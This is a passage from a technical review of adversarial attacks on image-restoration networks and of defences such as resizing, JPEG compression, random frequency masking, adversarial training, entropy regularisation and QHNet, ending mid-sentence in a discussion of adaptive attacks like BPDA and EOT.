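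The ranking also depends on how strongly each method was applied. JPEG at quality 95 would remove less of both the picture and the perturbation than at quality 75, and the effects of random resizing and bit-depth reduction also vary with their settings. A fairer comparison would adjust the defences until they all reduced the quality of clean images equally, then measure the damage under attack. JPEG protects better than random resizing in the published ranking, but it may simply make a similar trade-off at a stronger setting.

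### Random masking of fine patterns

A defence that acted only on attacked images could largely avoid this drawback. In *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks*, Yue, Li and colleagues (2021) tried this with a detector and a set of random masks. They built both into CDC, a network for enlarging real photographs. The small images in this task come from a camera's zoom setting rather than from shrinking a larger file.

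Each mask starts with a cosine transform like the one in JPEG, but of the whole image instead of small blocks. This gives one coefficient for each pair of vertical and horizontal frequencies $(u,v)$. In an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, the relative distance of a coefficient from the lowest frequency is

$$r=\frac{\sqrt{u^2+v^2}}{\sqrt{(H-1)^2+(W-1)^2}},$$

which runs from 0 for a flat tone to 1 for the finest pattern. The mask keeps every coefficient up to a threshold, which it draws at random between 0.43 and 0.5 each time. Above the threshold it keeps some coefficients and sets the others to zero, and then it transforms the result back into an image.

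The printed formula for this last choice conflicts with the explanation around it. According to the text, higher frequencies are more likely to contain the perturbation, so the mask should erase them more often. In the formula, however, a mask value of 1 keeps a coefficient, and the value is 1 with probability $r$. A coefficient at $r=0.9$ would therefore survive 90% of the time and one at $r=0.5$ only half the time. Replacing $r$ with $1-r$ would make the formula fit the text. The difference is large, as a calculation for a single mask on a square image shows:

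| Operation on a perturbation of 8 levels | Coefficients erased above the threshold | Random pattern shrinks to | Chessboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask as printed (keep with probability $r$) | 34% | 7.1 levels | survives almost entirely |
| Mask as explained (erase with probability $r$) | 66% | 6.0 levels | disappears almost entirely |
| One-pixel linear resize | – | 4.3 levels | shrinks to 1.6 levels |

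The mask as printed would leave the finest patterns almost untouched. Super-resolution networks are especially sensitive to these patterns, so the printed version is probably a misprint. Anyone reproducing the results would have to check the code or test both versions. Even the corrected mask weakens a random pattern less than the one-pixel resize does. But this calculation covers only the first of the complete system's 13 masks, which is applied to the input. The other 12 are applied to features inside the network, two in each of CDC's six main modules, so the method is only partly a pre-processing defence.

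The detector works on the cosine transform of the input. It averages the colour channels, pools the coefficients in three-by-three blocks and passes them through three small layers that classify the image as attacked or clean. Images classified as clean skip all 13 masks.

Yue and colleagues trained on 495 pairs of photographs and tested on 100 others at fourfold enlargement. They attacked with 10 steps of I-FGSM and, unlike Choi and colleagues, compared the outputs with the ground truth. They call the attack white-box but do not explain how the attacker handled the random masks or the detector's yes-or-no decision.

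| Version of CDC | No attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.33 dB | 23.05 dB | 18.98 dB |
| Fixed masks | 28.27 dB | 24.28 dB | 21.80 dB |
| Random masks | 28.56 dB | 25.81 dB | 23.97 dB |
| Adversarial training | 29.27 dB | 23.78 dB | 22.13 dB |
| Random masks and adversarial training | 28.45 dB | 27.67 dB | 26.73 dB |
| Random masks, adversarial training and detector | 29.30 dB | 27.65 dB | 26.88 dB |

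At an attack budget of 8, the full system reduced the typical error from about 29 levels to between 11 and 12, compared with just under 9 without an attack. Random masks performed better than fixed ones on both clean and attacked images, probably because they preserve some real texture. Combining masking with adversarial training gives almost the sum of their separate gains (5.0 dB and 3.2 dB), which suggests that they address different parts of the problem.

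The detector contributes almost nothing under attack, but on clean images it recovers 0.85 dB that the masks would otherwise remove. The same kind of detector could in principle restrict resizing or JPEG compression to attacked images. If it recognised attacks reliably, this would avoid most of the quality loss they cause on clean images.

The researchers also tested JPEG compression and random resizing on CDC's inputs. At a budget of 8, the full system scored 1.05 dB higher than the best of the other defences, so neither JPEG nor random resizing can have exceeded 25.8 dB. This does not establish that masking is better than resizing, because the full system included adversarial training, which the researchers otherwise gave only to two rival methods, one that suppresses all high frequencies and one that denoises internal features. Random masks without adversarial training scored 23.97 dB,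 but the paper's text gives no separate score for random resizing to compare with this.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the input alone and changes the network's parameters $\theta$. For each training image, an attack first looks for the perturbation that does the most damage, and the training step then adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage. With $y$ as the ground truth, the aim is

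$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|d_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert f_\theta(x+d)-y\rVert\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the training images. The inner search makes training slow. Lao and colleagues put the slowdown at more than sixfold, and Frants and Again (2025), in *Quaternion-Hadamard Network*, cite up to ten times the normal cost as a reason to train a separate cleaning network instead.

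An option that takes less computation is to retrain only part of an already trained network. Vasilescu, Neacșu and Faur (2025) did this for three haze-removal networks in *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing*. In their most effective version, they inserted new layers after each attention block and trained only those layers. The new layers initially pass their input on unchanged, so the network starts out working as before. Training took 15 rounds of 5,000 image patches on one graphics card, with attacks that changed each pixel value by at most one level.

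They also tried TRADES, a variant that trains on the clean image and adds a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for any difference between the clean and attacked outputs. The table compares the outputs of the smallest network, DehazeFormer-T, with the ground truth.

| DehazeFormer-T | No attack | Budget 1 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.71 dB | 16.26 dB | 13.35 dB |
| TRADES, $\lambda=0.1$ | 33.65 dB | 17.06 dB | 13.73 dB |
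| TRADES, $\lambda=0.5$ | 32.19 dB | 23.48 dB | 16.69 dB |
| TRADES, $\lambda=1$ | 30.92 dB | 26.47 dB | 19.80 dB |
| Adversarial training | 31.48 dB | 26.54 dB | 19.44 dB |

A change of one brightness level raised the original network's typical error from 5 levels to 39. Adversarial training reduced the error under attack to 12 but raised the error on clean images to about 7. Increasing the weight $\lambda$, like strengthening a blur, gives more protection but lowers quality on clean images. Protection also depends on the budget used in training. At a budget of 4, four times the training budget, even the best version remained below 20 dB.

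Changing very few parameters was sometimes enough. When the researchers trained only DehazeFormer-T's scaling factors and constant offsets, about 0.1% of its parameters, the network reached 25.44 dB at a budget of 1. The same method gave only 16.44 dB on MB-TaylorFormer, barely better than the original network's 15.81 dB. The new layers worked on all three networks.

Retraining DehazeFormer-T with TRADES also protected it on images unlike those in training. Hazy drone photographs scored 14.90 dB against the ground truth before processing. The original network raised this to 19.99 dB, but under attack its output scored 12.82 dB, lower than the unprocessed photographs. The retrained version scored 16.22 dB under attack and 19.70 dB without.

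The loss of quality on clean images differs widely between studies. CDC lost only 0.06 dB in the tests by Yue and colleagues, but DehazeFormer-T lost 2.2 dB and its larger version 3.7 dB. One likely reason is that Vasilescu and colleagues trained only on attacked images for these DehazeFormer results. With TRADES, which keeps the clean images, the larger version lost only 2.0 dB at $\lambda=0.5$.

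### Entropy regularisation

In 2020, Choi and colleagues proposed a way to make super-resolution networks robust without attacking them during training. It acts on the features just before the network enlarges the image. If these features can take almost any value, a small perturbation can change them a lot. The method therefore rewards the network for keeping the values within each feature channel close together.

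A small additional network estimates the probability $p(v)$ that a feature falls within a narrow range around the value $v$. The training loss then becomes

$$L=L_{\text{restoration}}-\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log_2 p(v_j),$$

where $L_{\text{restoration}}$ is the usual error against the ground truth and $v_1,\dots,v_M$ are the feature values. A value that shares its range with half of the others adds 1 to the sum, and one that shares it with only 1 in 64 adds 6. The second term is an estimate of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the values are. During training the method also adds random noise to the features, and the additional network is no longer needed once training ends.

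Noise did not help by itself, because EDSR trained with noise alone produced larger feature values, which reduced the noise's effect. The entropy term made it harder for the network to offset the noise in this way, and the noise then strengthened the protection.

At small budgets, the method improved results for almost every plotted combination of six super-resolution networks and two attacks. For the smaller version of EDSR, output PSNR under the feature disruptive attack rose from 31.65 to 41.03 dB at a budget of 4. The exception was CARN, already the most robust of the six, which did not improve under I-FGSM at that budget.

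The weight $\lambda$ again controls a trade-off. On unattacked images, the smaller EDSR scored 27.54 dB without the entropy term, 27.28 dB at the chosen weight of 1 and 26.41 dB at a weight of 10. The chosen version therefore lost 0.26 dB, compared with 1.2 dB for random resizing. This small loss against the ground truth rules out the possibility that the chosen version resists attacks simply by producing dull images, as a network whose features hardly vary could.

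On the smaller EDSR, entropy regularisation and adversarial training did about equally well against the feature disruptive attack, but entropy regularisation did better against I-FGSM. A network trained with both did best against each attack. The adversarial training used single-step attacks, though, and training on stronger attacks might have narrowed the gap.

In these tests, the attacker computed the perturbation for the retrained network. The test of resizing was easier, because the attacker computed the perturbation without including the resize.

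### Retraining, running time and clean quality

The next table summarises the drawbacks of the defences. The losses on unattacked images come from different networks and test sets, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Defence | Retraining | Extra work per image | Loss on unattacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | none | very little | 1.2 dB (smaller EDSR) |
| JPEG | none | very little | largest of the five defences in the 2021 study |
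| Bit-depth reduction | none | very little | lower than without it; no figure published in the 2021 study |
| Self-ensemble | none | seven more runs of the network | smallest of the five |
| Random masks with detector | whole network and detector | up to 13 cosine transforms and their inverses | 0.03 dB (CDC) |
| Entropy regularisation | whole network | none | 0.26 dB (smaller EDSR) |
| Adversarial training | whole network or part of it | none, or a few added layers | 0.06 dB (CDC) to 3.7 dB (DehazeFormer-B) |

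Someone who can retrain a super-resolution network has little reason to rely on resizing alone. Entropy regularisation reduces quality only about a fifth as much as resizing does on the same network, and adversarial training barely reduces it on CDC. But a company that licenses a finished network cannot retrain it, and retraining has to be repeated for every new network, whereas resizing works with any network straight away.

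If the network is not retrained, the choice of defence depends mostly on computing time. Self-ensemble is the safer option for still images, because it protected EDSR almost as well as the resize and keeps the quality of clean images. It runs the network eight times per frame, which may be too slow for video on a phone, and a light resize or mild JPEG compression is then the practical alternative. The lossy compression that many images and video frames have already undergone does not protect them from an attacker who adds the perturbation afterwards.

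## Does pre-processing protect networks that remove blur, noise, rain, haze and snow?

Pre-processing can protect networks that remove rain, haze and snow, but the good results so far come from one defence, QHNet, whose developers trained it on attacks against the same networks. An ordinary denoiser helps haze removal but can harm rain removal more than a weak attack does. There is much less direct evidence for networks that remove blur or noise. Resizing will probably help a deblurring network less than it helps EDSR, because coarse patterns do the most harm to a deblurring network and resizing preserves them.

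### Which patterns harm which task

In the 2021 tests by Choi and colleagues, the vulnerability index of the denoiser DnCNN stayed near 1, meaning its output changed about as much as its input. DeepDeblur sharpens photographs blurred by movement. The feature disruptive attack left its index near 1, but I-FGSM raised it far above that, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance in general.

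Fine patterns harmed super-resolution networks more than coarse ones did, but the reverse was true for DeepDeblur. In the example picture, only the coarse perturbation seriously damaged DeepDeblur's output. The researchers suggest that a deblurring network recovers detail from blurred regions, which contain mostly coarse patterns, so an error there spreads into the result.

A calculation can show how much less protection resizing might give a deblurring network. The coarse attack used the lowest quarter of frequencies (patterns that repeat every eight pixels or more), and the fine attack used the highest quarter. The table shows what resizing leaves of a perturbation with a typical size of 8 levels, assuming the perturbation contains all the patterns in its range equally.

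| Operation | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter | All frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel linear resize | 7.5 levels | 1.7 levels | 4.3 levels |
| Halve the width and height, then restore | 8 levels | 0 | 4 levels |
| Quarter the width and height, then restore | 8 levels | 0 | 2 levels |

The last two rows assume an ideal anti-aliasing filter. Even shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width and height would leave the coarse perturbation intact. JPEG at quality 75 would hardly weaken it either, because the perturbation's few coefficients would each be about 32, well above the rounding steps of 6 to 8 that JPEG uses for such patterns.

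This is an inference from one deblurring network. Choi and colleagues included random resizing among their defences but give no separate figures for DeepDeblur. The loss of quality on unattacked images may also be smaller than in super-resolution, since a blurred photograph has little fine detail to lose.

Resizing may be an even worse defence for denoising networks. Choi and colleagues computed one universal perturbation for each network, and the one for DnCNN contained groups of coloured pixels instead of fine grain. They explain that DnCNN would have removed grain as noise. These larger groups survive resizing better than grain does. Resizing also blends the noise of neighbouring pixels, while DnCNN was trained to remove noise that is independent at every pixel. Blended noise looks more like real texture, so resizing might make denoising worse even without an attack.

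### Denoisers under later attacks

Later work suggests that DnCNN is less safe than it seemed. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (2023) describes denoising-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent for denoisers. Perturbations computed for one denoiser also worked on all the others tested, including networks with quite different designs.

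The two findings are compatible because the 2021 index measures only whether a denoiser amplifies a perturbation, while the 2023 test is a search for small changes that make a denoiser fail on noisy pictures it had cleaned successfully before the change.

*Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models* (2024) examines why these attacks transfer so well when projected gradient descent usually transfers poorly. It concludes that the attacks transfer because denoisers behave alike in the neighbourhood of every input, even though their designs differ. If a company puts a private denoiser in front of another network as pre-processing, an attacker may therefore be able to prepare a perturbation on a free one.

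### Attacks on deblurring

Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022) attacked four networks in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring*. Two are "blind", meaning they receive only the blurred picture. The other two also receive the blur kernel, a small grid of weights that describes how the blur spread each point. The researchers applied eight kernels to five faces and five other photographs, and computed each perturbation in 250 steps, or 500 for targeted attacks. The table gives the results for faces at a budget of 4.

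| Network | Knows the blur | No attack | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack: output compared with the attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet | no | 26.81 dB | 11.29 dB | 26.80 dB |
| DeblurGANv2 | no | 27.13 dB | 5.65 dB | 20.57 dB |
| Deep Wiener network | yes | 22.91 dB | 11.65 dB | 11.31 dB |
| Recurrent gradient descent network | yes | 26.98 dB | 24.13 dB | 10.19 dB |

The third and fourth columns compare the output with the real sharp image. The last column shows how far an attacker can control the result. MPRNet's output was as close to the attacker's chosen face as it normally is to the true one. In the published examples, attacks made blind networks output a baby instead of a woman and a tiger instead of an elephant. A smaller targeted change, from "30" to "90" on a speed limit sign, also worked on both blind networks at a budget of 4.

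Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the blind networks did worse because their task has more possible solutions and because, unlike the other two networks, they were trained without added noise. Training with noise is clearly not enough to protect a network, because the deep Wiener network was trained that way and also failed under the untargeted attack. The recurrent network's good result may be partly an artefact of the test. To save computation, the researchers computed its perturbations on a version with 10 internal steps and then tested them on a version with 50. Perturbations computed on the 50-step version might have done more damage.

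The study tested no defence, but it recommends robust training or more robust designs. Resizing would create an extra problem for networks that receive the blur kernel. It adds its own blur, strongest in the middle of the picture, so the kernel would no longer describe the input correctly.

### Attacks on rain and haze removal

For rain, the most useful comparison is with the untreated rainy picture. In *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested six networks against 20-step attacks at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8. On Rain100H, a set of pictures with heavy artificial rain, the networks normally score 26 to 31 dB. Under attack, they averaged 8.8 to 13.5 dB across the four budgets, compared with 12.05 dB for the untreated pictures. On street scenes from RainCityscape, every network averaged below 13.3 dB under attack, much worse than the 19.71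 dB of the untreated pictures.

Some of the attacks are specific to rain. One changes only the pixels that rain covers, where people are less likely to notice the changes. Another makes the output as similar as possible to the input, so the network leaves the rain in place.

Yu and colleagues defended the networks through their design and training. Adding an attention module to the network RCDNet raised its average PSNR under attack on Rain100H from 12.3 to 16.1 dB. The best version combined several such changes with a training penalty for differences between clean and attacked outputs, as in TRADES. It averaged 24.5 dB, compared with 13.5 dB for MPRNet, the most robust existing network on that set. Without the penalty it reached only 15.4 dB, so most of the gain came from training with the penalty. On unattacked pictures, the best version had an SSIM of 0.867, compared with 0.897 for MPRNet.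 All of these changes require retraining, and the study includes no pre-processing defence.

The work on haze also relies on retraining. In *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient*, Gui, Cong and colleagues (2023) attacked six networks, using 10 steps. One of their attacks preserves the haze. Another changes only the haziest parts of the picture and was nearly as strong as changing the whole picture. The table shows results for four networks on Foggy-City, a set of street scenes, with an attack budget of 8.

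| Network | No attack | Random noise | Attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4KDehazing | 31.46 dB | 21.06 dB | 12.36 dB | 24.53 dB | 22.50 dB |
| GCANet | 31.54 dB | 25.27 dB | 10.43 dB | 30.06 dB | 20.88 dB |
| GridDehazeNet | 30.51 dB | 17.22 dB | 12.93 dB | 29.97 dB | 19.21 dB |
| MSBDN | 30.38 dB | 26.07 dB | 11.15 dB | 29.37 dB | 20.43 dB |

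Gui and colleagues describe the loss on unattacked images as slight, which is fair for three of the networks. But 4KDehazing lost 6.9 dB on this dataset and 8.1 dB on another, D-Hazy.

The column for random noise matters most for pre-processing, because the errors that a defence leaves behind can ruin a sensitive network's output even if they no longer target the network. GridDehazeNet lost 13 dB to random noise. A defence for a network this sensitive has to remove most of the perturbation and add very little error of its own.

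Newer transformer networks appear to tolerate weak noise better. When Vasilescu and colleagues added random noise with a typical size of about 2.6 levels, the score of DehazeFormer-B, the larger version of DehazeFormer, fell only from 34.86 to 33.42 dB. An attack with a budget of 1 reduced it to 17.56 dB.

Vasilescu and colleagues also tried an attack that changes a single pixel by any amount, which lowered DehazeFormer-B's performance by 2.8 dB. Changing eight pixels lowered it by 5.7 dB. Resizing the picture by one pixel with linear interpolation would reduce a single-pixel spike in the middle of the picture to a quarter of its height, but would spread the rest over the neighbouring pixels. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, should remove an isolated spike completely. They did not test either defence.

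### How QHNet estimates a perturbation

The Quaternion-Hadamard Network (QHNet), which Frants and Agaian presented in 2025, is the most developed pre-processing defence for these tasks. It estimates the perturbation as a separate image and subtracts it from the attacked picture. The restoration network, which needs no changes, then processes the result.

QHNet separates the perturbation from the picture partly with a Hadamard transform, which describes a group of values by sums and differences. For four pixels $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, one common version computes

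$$\tfrac12(a+b+c+d),\quad \tfrac12(a-b+c-d),\quad \tfrac12(a+b-c-d),\quad \tfrac12(a-b-c+d).$$

The first coefficient gives the overall brightness, and each of the others measures how strongly the row follows a particular pattern of light and dark. The calculation is very fast because it consists almost entirely of additions and subtractions. The same operation turns the coefficients back into pixels.

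| | Pixels | Brightness | Light–dark–light–dark | Light–light–dark–dark | Light–dark–dark–light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 100, 104, 108, 112 | 212 | −4 | −8 | 0 |
| Perturbation | +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked picture | 108, 96, 116, 104 | 212 | 12 | −8 | 0 |

The whole perturbation is in one coefficient. Setting that coefficient to zero and transforming back gives 102, 102, 110, 110, which is at most 2 levels from the original instead of 8. But real stripes of 100, 120, 100, 120 have a coefficient of −20 in the same place, so a fixed rule that set it to zero would erase the stripes too. A trained network can also use the surrounding picture to decide what to keep.

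The next step is thresholding, which treats small and large coefficients differently. The wavelet defence described earlier sets small ones to zero. QHNet uses a more flexible rule with adjustable numbers. For grey pictures under a single-step attack, Frants and Again give fitted values that, read in order, amount to

$$T(x)=\begin{cases}0.999\,x-0.940\,\mathrm{sign}(x) & \text{if } |x|>1,\\ 0.707\,x+0.014\,x^3+0.008\,x^5 & \text{if } |x|<1.\end{cases}$$

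A coefficient of 10 becomes 9.05, one of 2 becomes 1.06, and one of 0.5 becomes 0.36. The output drops sharply at the threshold, where 0.99 becomes 0.72 and 1.01 becomes 0.07. A tiny change in a coefficient near the threshold can therefore change the result a lot, as with bit-depth reduction. The next section examines the claim that this sharp drop stops gradient-based attackers from getting through the layer.

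QHNet applies the transform and thresholding to internal features at full, half and quarter resolution, and adjusts the thresholds during training. The "quaternion" in its name refers to storing a pixel's red, green and blue values as parts of a single number, which makes the network smaller by letting its layers share weights between colours. A version without quaternions needed 16.8 million parameters instead of 3.7 million and scored slightly lower.

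The Hadamard block and the thresholding, which give QHNet its name, seem to contribute little accuracy. The complete network scored 43.31 dB, and removing either one alone lowered the score to 43.23 dB. Removing the attention modules or the final refinement step lowered it by about 0.5 dB each. Most of QHNet's performance must come from ordinary network components and from what it learned in training.

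### QHNet against a denoiser and ESRGAN

Frants and Agaian trained QHNet on 11,190 attacked pictures with rain, haze or snow, each paired with its unattacked version. The attacks used perturbation budgets from 2 to 15 and up to 11 steps. For comparison, they also placed two general-purpose networks, ESRGAN and the denoiser KBNet, in front of the restoration networks. The attacker computed every perturbation for the restoration network alone, so these are grey-box attacks, although the paper calls them white-box.

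The table compares the final outputs with the ground truth. The weak attack takes one step with a budget of 2, and the others take five or ten steps with a budget of 5.

| Task and network | No attack | Attack | No defence | ESRGAN | Denoiser | QHNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze, DehazeFormer | 26.21 dB | weak | 20.95 | 21.09 | 21.05 | 22.83 |
| Haze, DehazeFormer | 26.21 dB | 5 steps | 9.19 | 9.86 | 19.24 | 22.08 |
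| Haze, DSANet | 27.28 dB | weak | 18.88 | 19.06 | 23.17 | 21.59 |
| Rain, Restormer | 29.58 dB | weak | 28.02 | 27.82 | 18.74 | 28.86 |
| Rain, Restormer | 29.58 dB | 10 steps | 15.19 | 18.07 | 18.69 | 27.22 |
| Snow, DSANet | 29.04 dB | 10 steps | 7.37 | 11.18 | 17.62 | 28.53 |
| Snow, OKNet | 29.08 dB | weak | 12.36 | 17.25 | 22.98 | 24.63 |
| Snow, OKNet | 29.08 dB | 10 steps | 5.47 | 5.47 | 21.00 | 24.64 |

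QHNet is clearly the best of the three against the strong attacks. Under a ten-step attack, it reduced the typical error of Restormer's output from 44 brightness levels to 11, compared with 8.5 without an attack. Under a five-step attack on DehazeFormer, it reduced the error from 89 levels to 20.

ESRGAN barely helped with haze removal, although super-resolution had restored most of a classifier's accuracy in several tests described earlier. Perturbations for haze removal may be coarser and so pass through ESRGAN unchanged, but nobody appears to have measured this. A defence that works for classifiers does not necessarily work for haze removal.

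The denoiser helped with hazy images, which are smooth, so fine noise stands out. On rainy images, placing it before Restormer was harmful, lowering the score under the weak attack from 28.02 to 18.74 dB. Rain streaks are thin, bright and irregular, much like noise, so the denoiser probably smears or partly removes them, leaving Restormer with a kind of rain that was absent from its training data.

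QHNet did not always score highest, although Frants and Again write that it consistently does. In their results for the weak attack on haze removal, the denoiser had a higher PSNR than QHNet on three of the five networks. QHNet had a higher SSIM than the denoiser on two of those three and an equal SSIM on the third.

A bigger problem is that QHNet was trained on attacks against the same networks used in the test, and the paper does not mention training KBNet or ESRGAN on the same pictures. The results therefore do not separate the effect of QHNet's design from the effect of its training data, and KBNet might do nearly as well after the same training. The paper describes QHNet as independent of the restoration network because one set of parameters protects all the networks, but it includes no test on a network whose attacks were left out of the training data, though such a test would be easy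 to run.

### What QHNet may cost on unattacked images

Frants and Again report no scores for unattacked pictures that pass through QHNet. Another version of their abstract, which calls QHNet a purification-based defence, mentions preserving fine structure but also gives no such scores. The published table still allows a rough estimate of the loss QHNet itself causes, because if the final score stays the same however strong the attack is, the remaining loss probably comes from the defence.

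Restormer with the denoiser in front of it scored between 18.69 and 18.74 dB under all three attacks, about 11 dB below its normal 29.58 dB. The denoiser would very likely cause a similar loss on unattacked rain pictures.

For QHNet, the estimated loss varies widely between networks. DSANet's scores for snow stayed close to 28.5 dB under every attack, 0.5 dB below normal. OKNet's stayed at 24.6 dB, 4.5 dB below normal. A 4.5 dB loss on every unattacked picture would be hard to accept unless attacks were common.

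For haze, some scores rose as the attack became stronger. With QHNet, DSANet scored 21.59 dB under the weak attack, 23.60 dB with five steps and 25.07 dB with ten. This is plausibly because QHNet detects strong perturbations more easily than weak ones. If so, an unattacked hazy picture might be a hard case, because QHNet should subtract nothing from it. As with resizing, a reliable detector could let such pictures bypass the defence.

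### Transformer and diffusion networks

QHNet's tests include transformers such as DehazeFormer and Restormer, so there is some evidence that pre-processing protects this kind of network. There appear to be no tests from 2025 or 2026 of a separate pre-processing defence for networks that restore images by diffusion or flow matching. Flow matching moves an image in small steps along a learned path towards a realistic result.

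The closest evidence again concerns faces with a mixture of blur, noise, low resolution and compression. In the query-only attack from *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, the output of the flow network ELIR changed on average 13 times as much as its input, while the ratio for PMRF, which also uses flow matching, was 0.47. PMRF first estimates the average of all plausible faces, which is smooth, and then adds realistic detail. The first stage resembles a built-in pre-processing step and may absorb part of the perturbation. But a simpler flow network without such a stage, based on the software BayesFlow, had an average ratio of 0.25, so the stage is not necessary for a low ratio.

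The defence in that paper, LipsFlower, changes the network and its training. It is based on a bound on how much a perturbation can grow along the path. Suppose the path starts from the degraded picture with some added noise, and two nearby images never move apart faster than $\rho$ times their current distance. Their distance can then grow by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$ over the whole path, or about 2.7 if $\rho$ is 1. LipsFlower penalises large values of this rate in training but does not guarantee a limit.

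For the network that starts from the degraded picture, LipsFlower lowered the worst ratio from 1.66 to 1.12, with a loss of 0.31 dB on unattacked images. For the BayesFlow network, it lowered the worst ratio from 0.73 to 0.56, but the loss was 2.32 dB and the average ratio rose slightly.

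## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows about them?

Nobody appears to have published a test that settles whether the one-pixel resize, random masking or QHNet holds against an attacker who knows about it. The tests of the resize and QHNet used perturbations aimed at the restoration network alone. Those in the masking tests may also have targeted the masking, but the paper omits important details. Many pre-processing defences for classifiers did well until attackers accounted for them when computing the perturbations.

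### Attacking through a resize

In 2019, Choi and colleagues ran 50 steps of I-FGSM against EDSR alone and then resized the attacked image, so the attacker could not correct for the resize. An adaptive attacker runs I-FGSM on the resize and EDSR together, which takes almost no extra computation because the resize is linear.

Let $L(z)=\lVert f(z)-f(Rx)\rVert_2$ be the loss when the network receives the image $z$. For an attacked image $x'$, the network receives $Rx'$, and the chain rule gives

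$$\nabla_{x'}\,L(Rx')=R^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla L(z)\Big|_{z=Rx'} .$$

The transpose $R^{\mathsf T}$ applies the resize weights in reverse. The gradient at each input pixel is the sum of the gradients at the restored pixels it influenced, weighted by its influence on each. The attacker uses the sign of this result in the I-FGSM update, and the rest of the attack stays the same.

In the four-pixel row from earlier, the defence $R$ replaces each pair of pixels with their average. Suppose the gradients at the network's input are +5, −3, +1 and −4, with or without the defence. An attacker who ignores the defence matches their signs and chooses +8, −8, +8, −8, which pair averaging cancels. An attacker who knows about the defence passes the gradients back through $R$, which averages them in pairs to give +1, +1, −1.5 and −1.5. This attacker therefore chooses +8, +8, −8, −8, which pair averaging leaves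 unchanged.

| Situation | Perturbation | What reaches the network | Estimated increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | +8, −8, +8, −8 | +8, −8, +8, −8 | 104 |
| Defence, attacker unaware of it | +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Defence, attacker aware of it | +8, +8, −8, −8 | +8, +8, −8, −8 | 40 |

The last column gives the sum of each gradient times the change that reaches the network. The defence looks perfect against the unaware attacker, and it still removes more than half of the informed attacker's effect because $R$ limits which perturbations are useful. If pre-processing halves an image's width and height by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels, the attacker controls only one value per block instead of four.

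Linear interpolation also cannot amplify a perturbation, because its weights are never negative and add up to 1. No pixel value that reaches the network changes by more than the budget, so an informed attacker can do no more damage than someone who perturbs the blurred image $Rx$ directly with the same budget.

The one-pixel linear resize restricts the attacker less than halving does. In a pattern of four raised pixels alternating with four lowered ones, the pixels inside each group keep their full change of 8 levels and those at the edges keep 4, even in the middle of a row, where the blur is strongest. Because the gradient already reflects the uneven blur, an attacker who follows it ends up with finer patterns in the corners and coarser ones in the middle.

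The resize probably still gives EDSR some protection, since super-resolution networks respond less to coarse patterns. The 25.01 dB measured with the resize is a best case, and the result under an adaptive attack would probably fall between that and the 16.14 dB measured without a defence. Self-ensemble is also vulnerable to an adaptive attack, because an attacker can compute the gradient through all eight runs of the network, which takes eight times the computation.

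### How hidden gradients give false confidence

Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the network robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed that they withstood fully informed attackers. Seven of them relied on this effect, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

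Bit-depth reduction is a simple example. With 3 bits, pixel values of 90 and 91 both become 73, so the gradient at 90 is zero and I-FGSM has no direction to follow. But 92 becomes 109. The attack fails because the gradient doesn't reflect this jump, although a harmful change is only two intensity values away.

Randomness can also mislead an attacker, since a gradient computed for one random size or mask may be wrong for the next. If a defence runs a network many times in a row, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large on its way back to the input.

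Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients does more damage than one with them.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not increase the damage.
- Even an unlimited budget does not defeat the defence completely.

Many researchers later took the absence of these signs of gradient obfuscation as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that gradients can be obfuscated without producing any of these signs, so the checklist can reveal the problem but cannot rule it out.

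### Approximating and averaging gradients

When a defence $g$ has no useful gradient, the attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence to compute the output and uses a smooth approximation of $g$ only to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues report that using the approximation for both steps made the attack much weaker or useless against some defences.

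If a defence changes images only slightly, the simplest approximation is to assume that it changes nothing when computing the gradient. The attacker runs the image through the real defence and uses the network's gradient at the processed image. Athalye and colleagues did this against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, two of five input transformations that Guo, Rana and colleagues had tested for classifiers in 2018. Athalye's group broke all five, and accuracy with the strongest fell from over 60% to zero.

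*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) confirms that this shortcut suits simple filters and JPEG, which leave most of an image's structure unchanged, but not diffusion networks, which alter even clean images substantially. For super-resolution, the shortcut may be too crude even for a simple blur. In the four-pixel example, an attacker who ignored pair averaging when computing the gradient would keep choosing +8, −8, +8, −8 and make no progress. The exact gradient of a resize is easy to compute, and an attack on JPEG should probably weaken the gradient for fine patterns just as JPEG weakens the patterns.

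For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random choices, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). For $k$ random resizes $R_1,\dots,R_k$, each step uses

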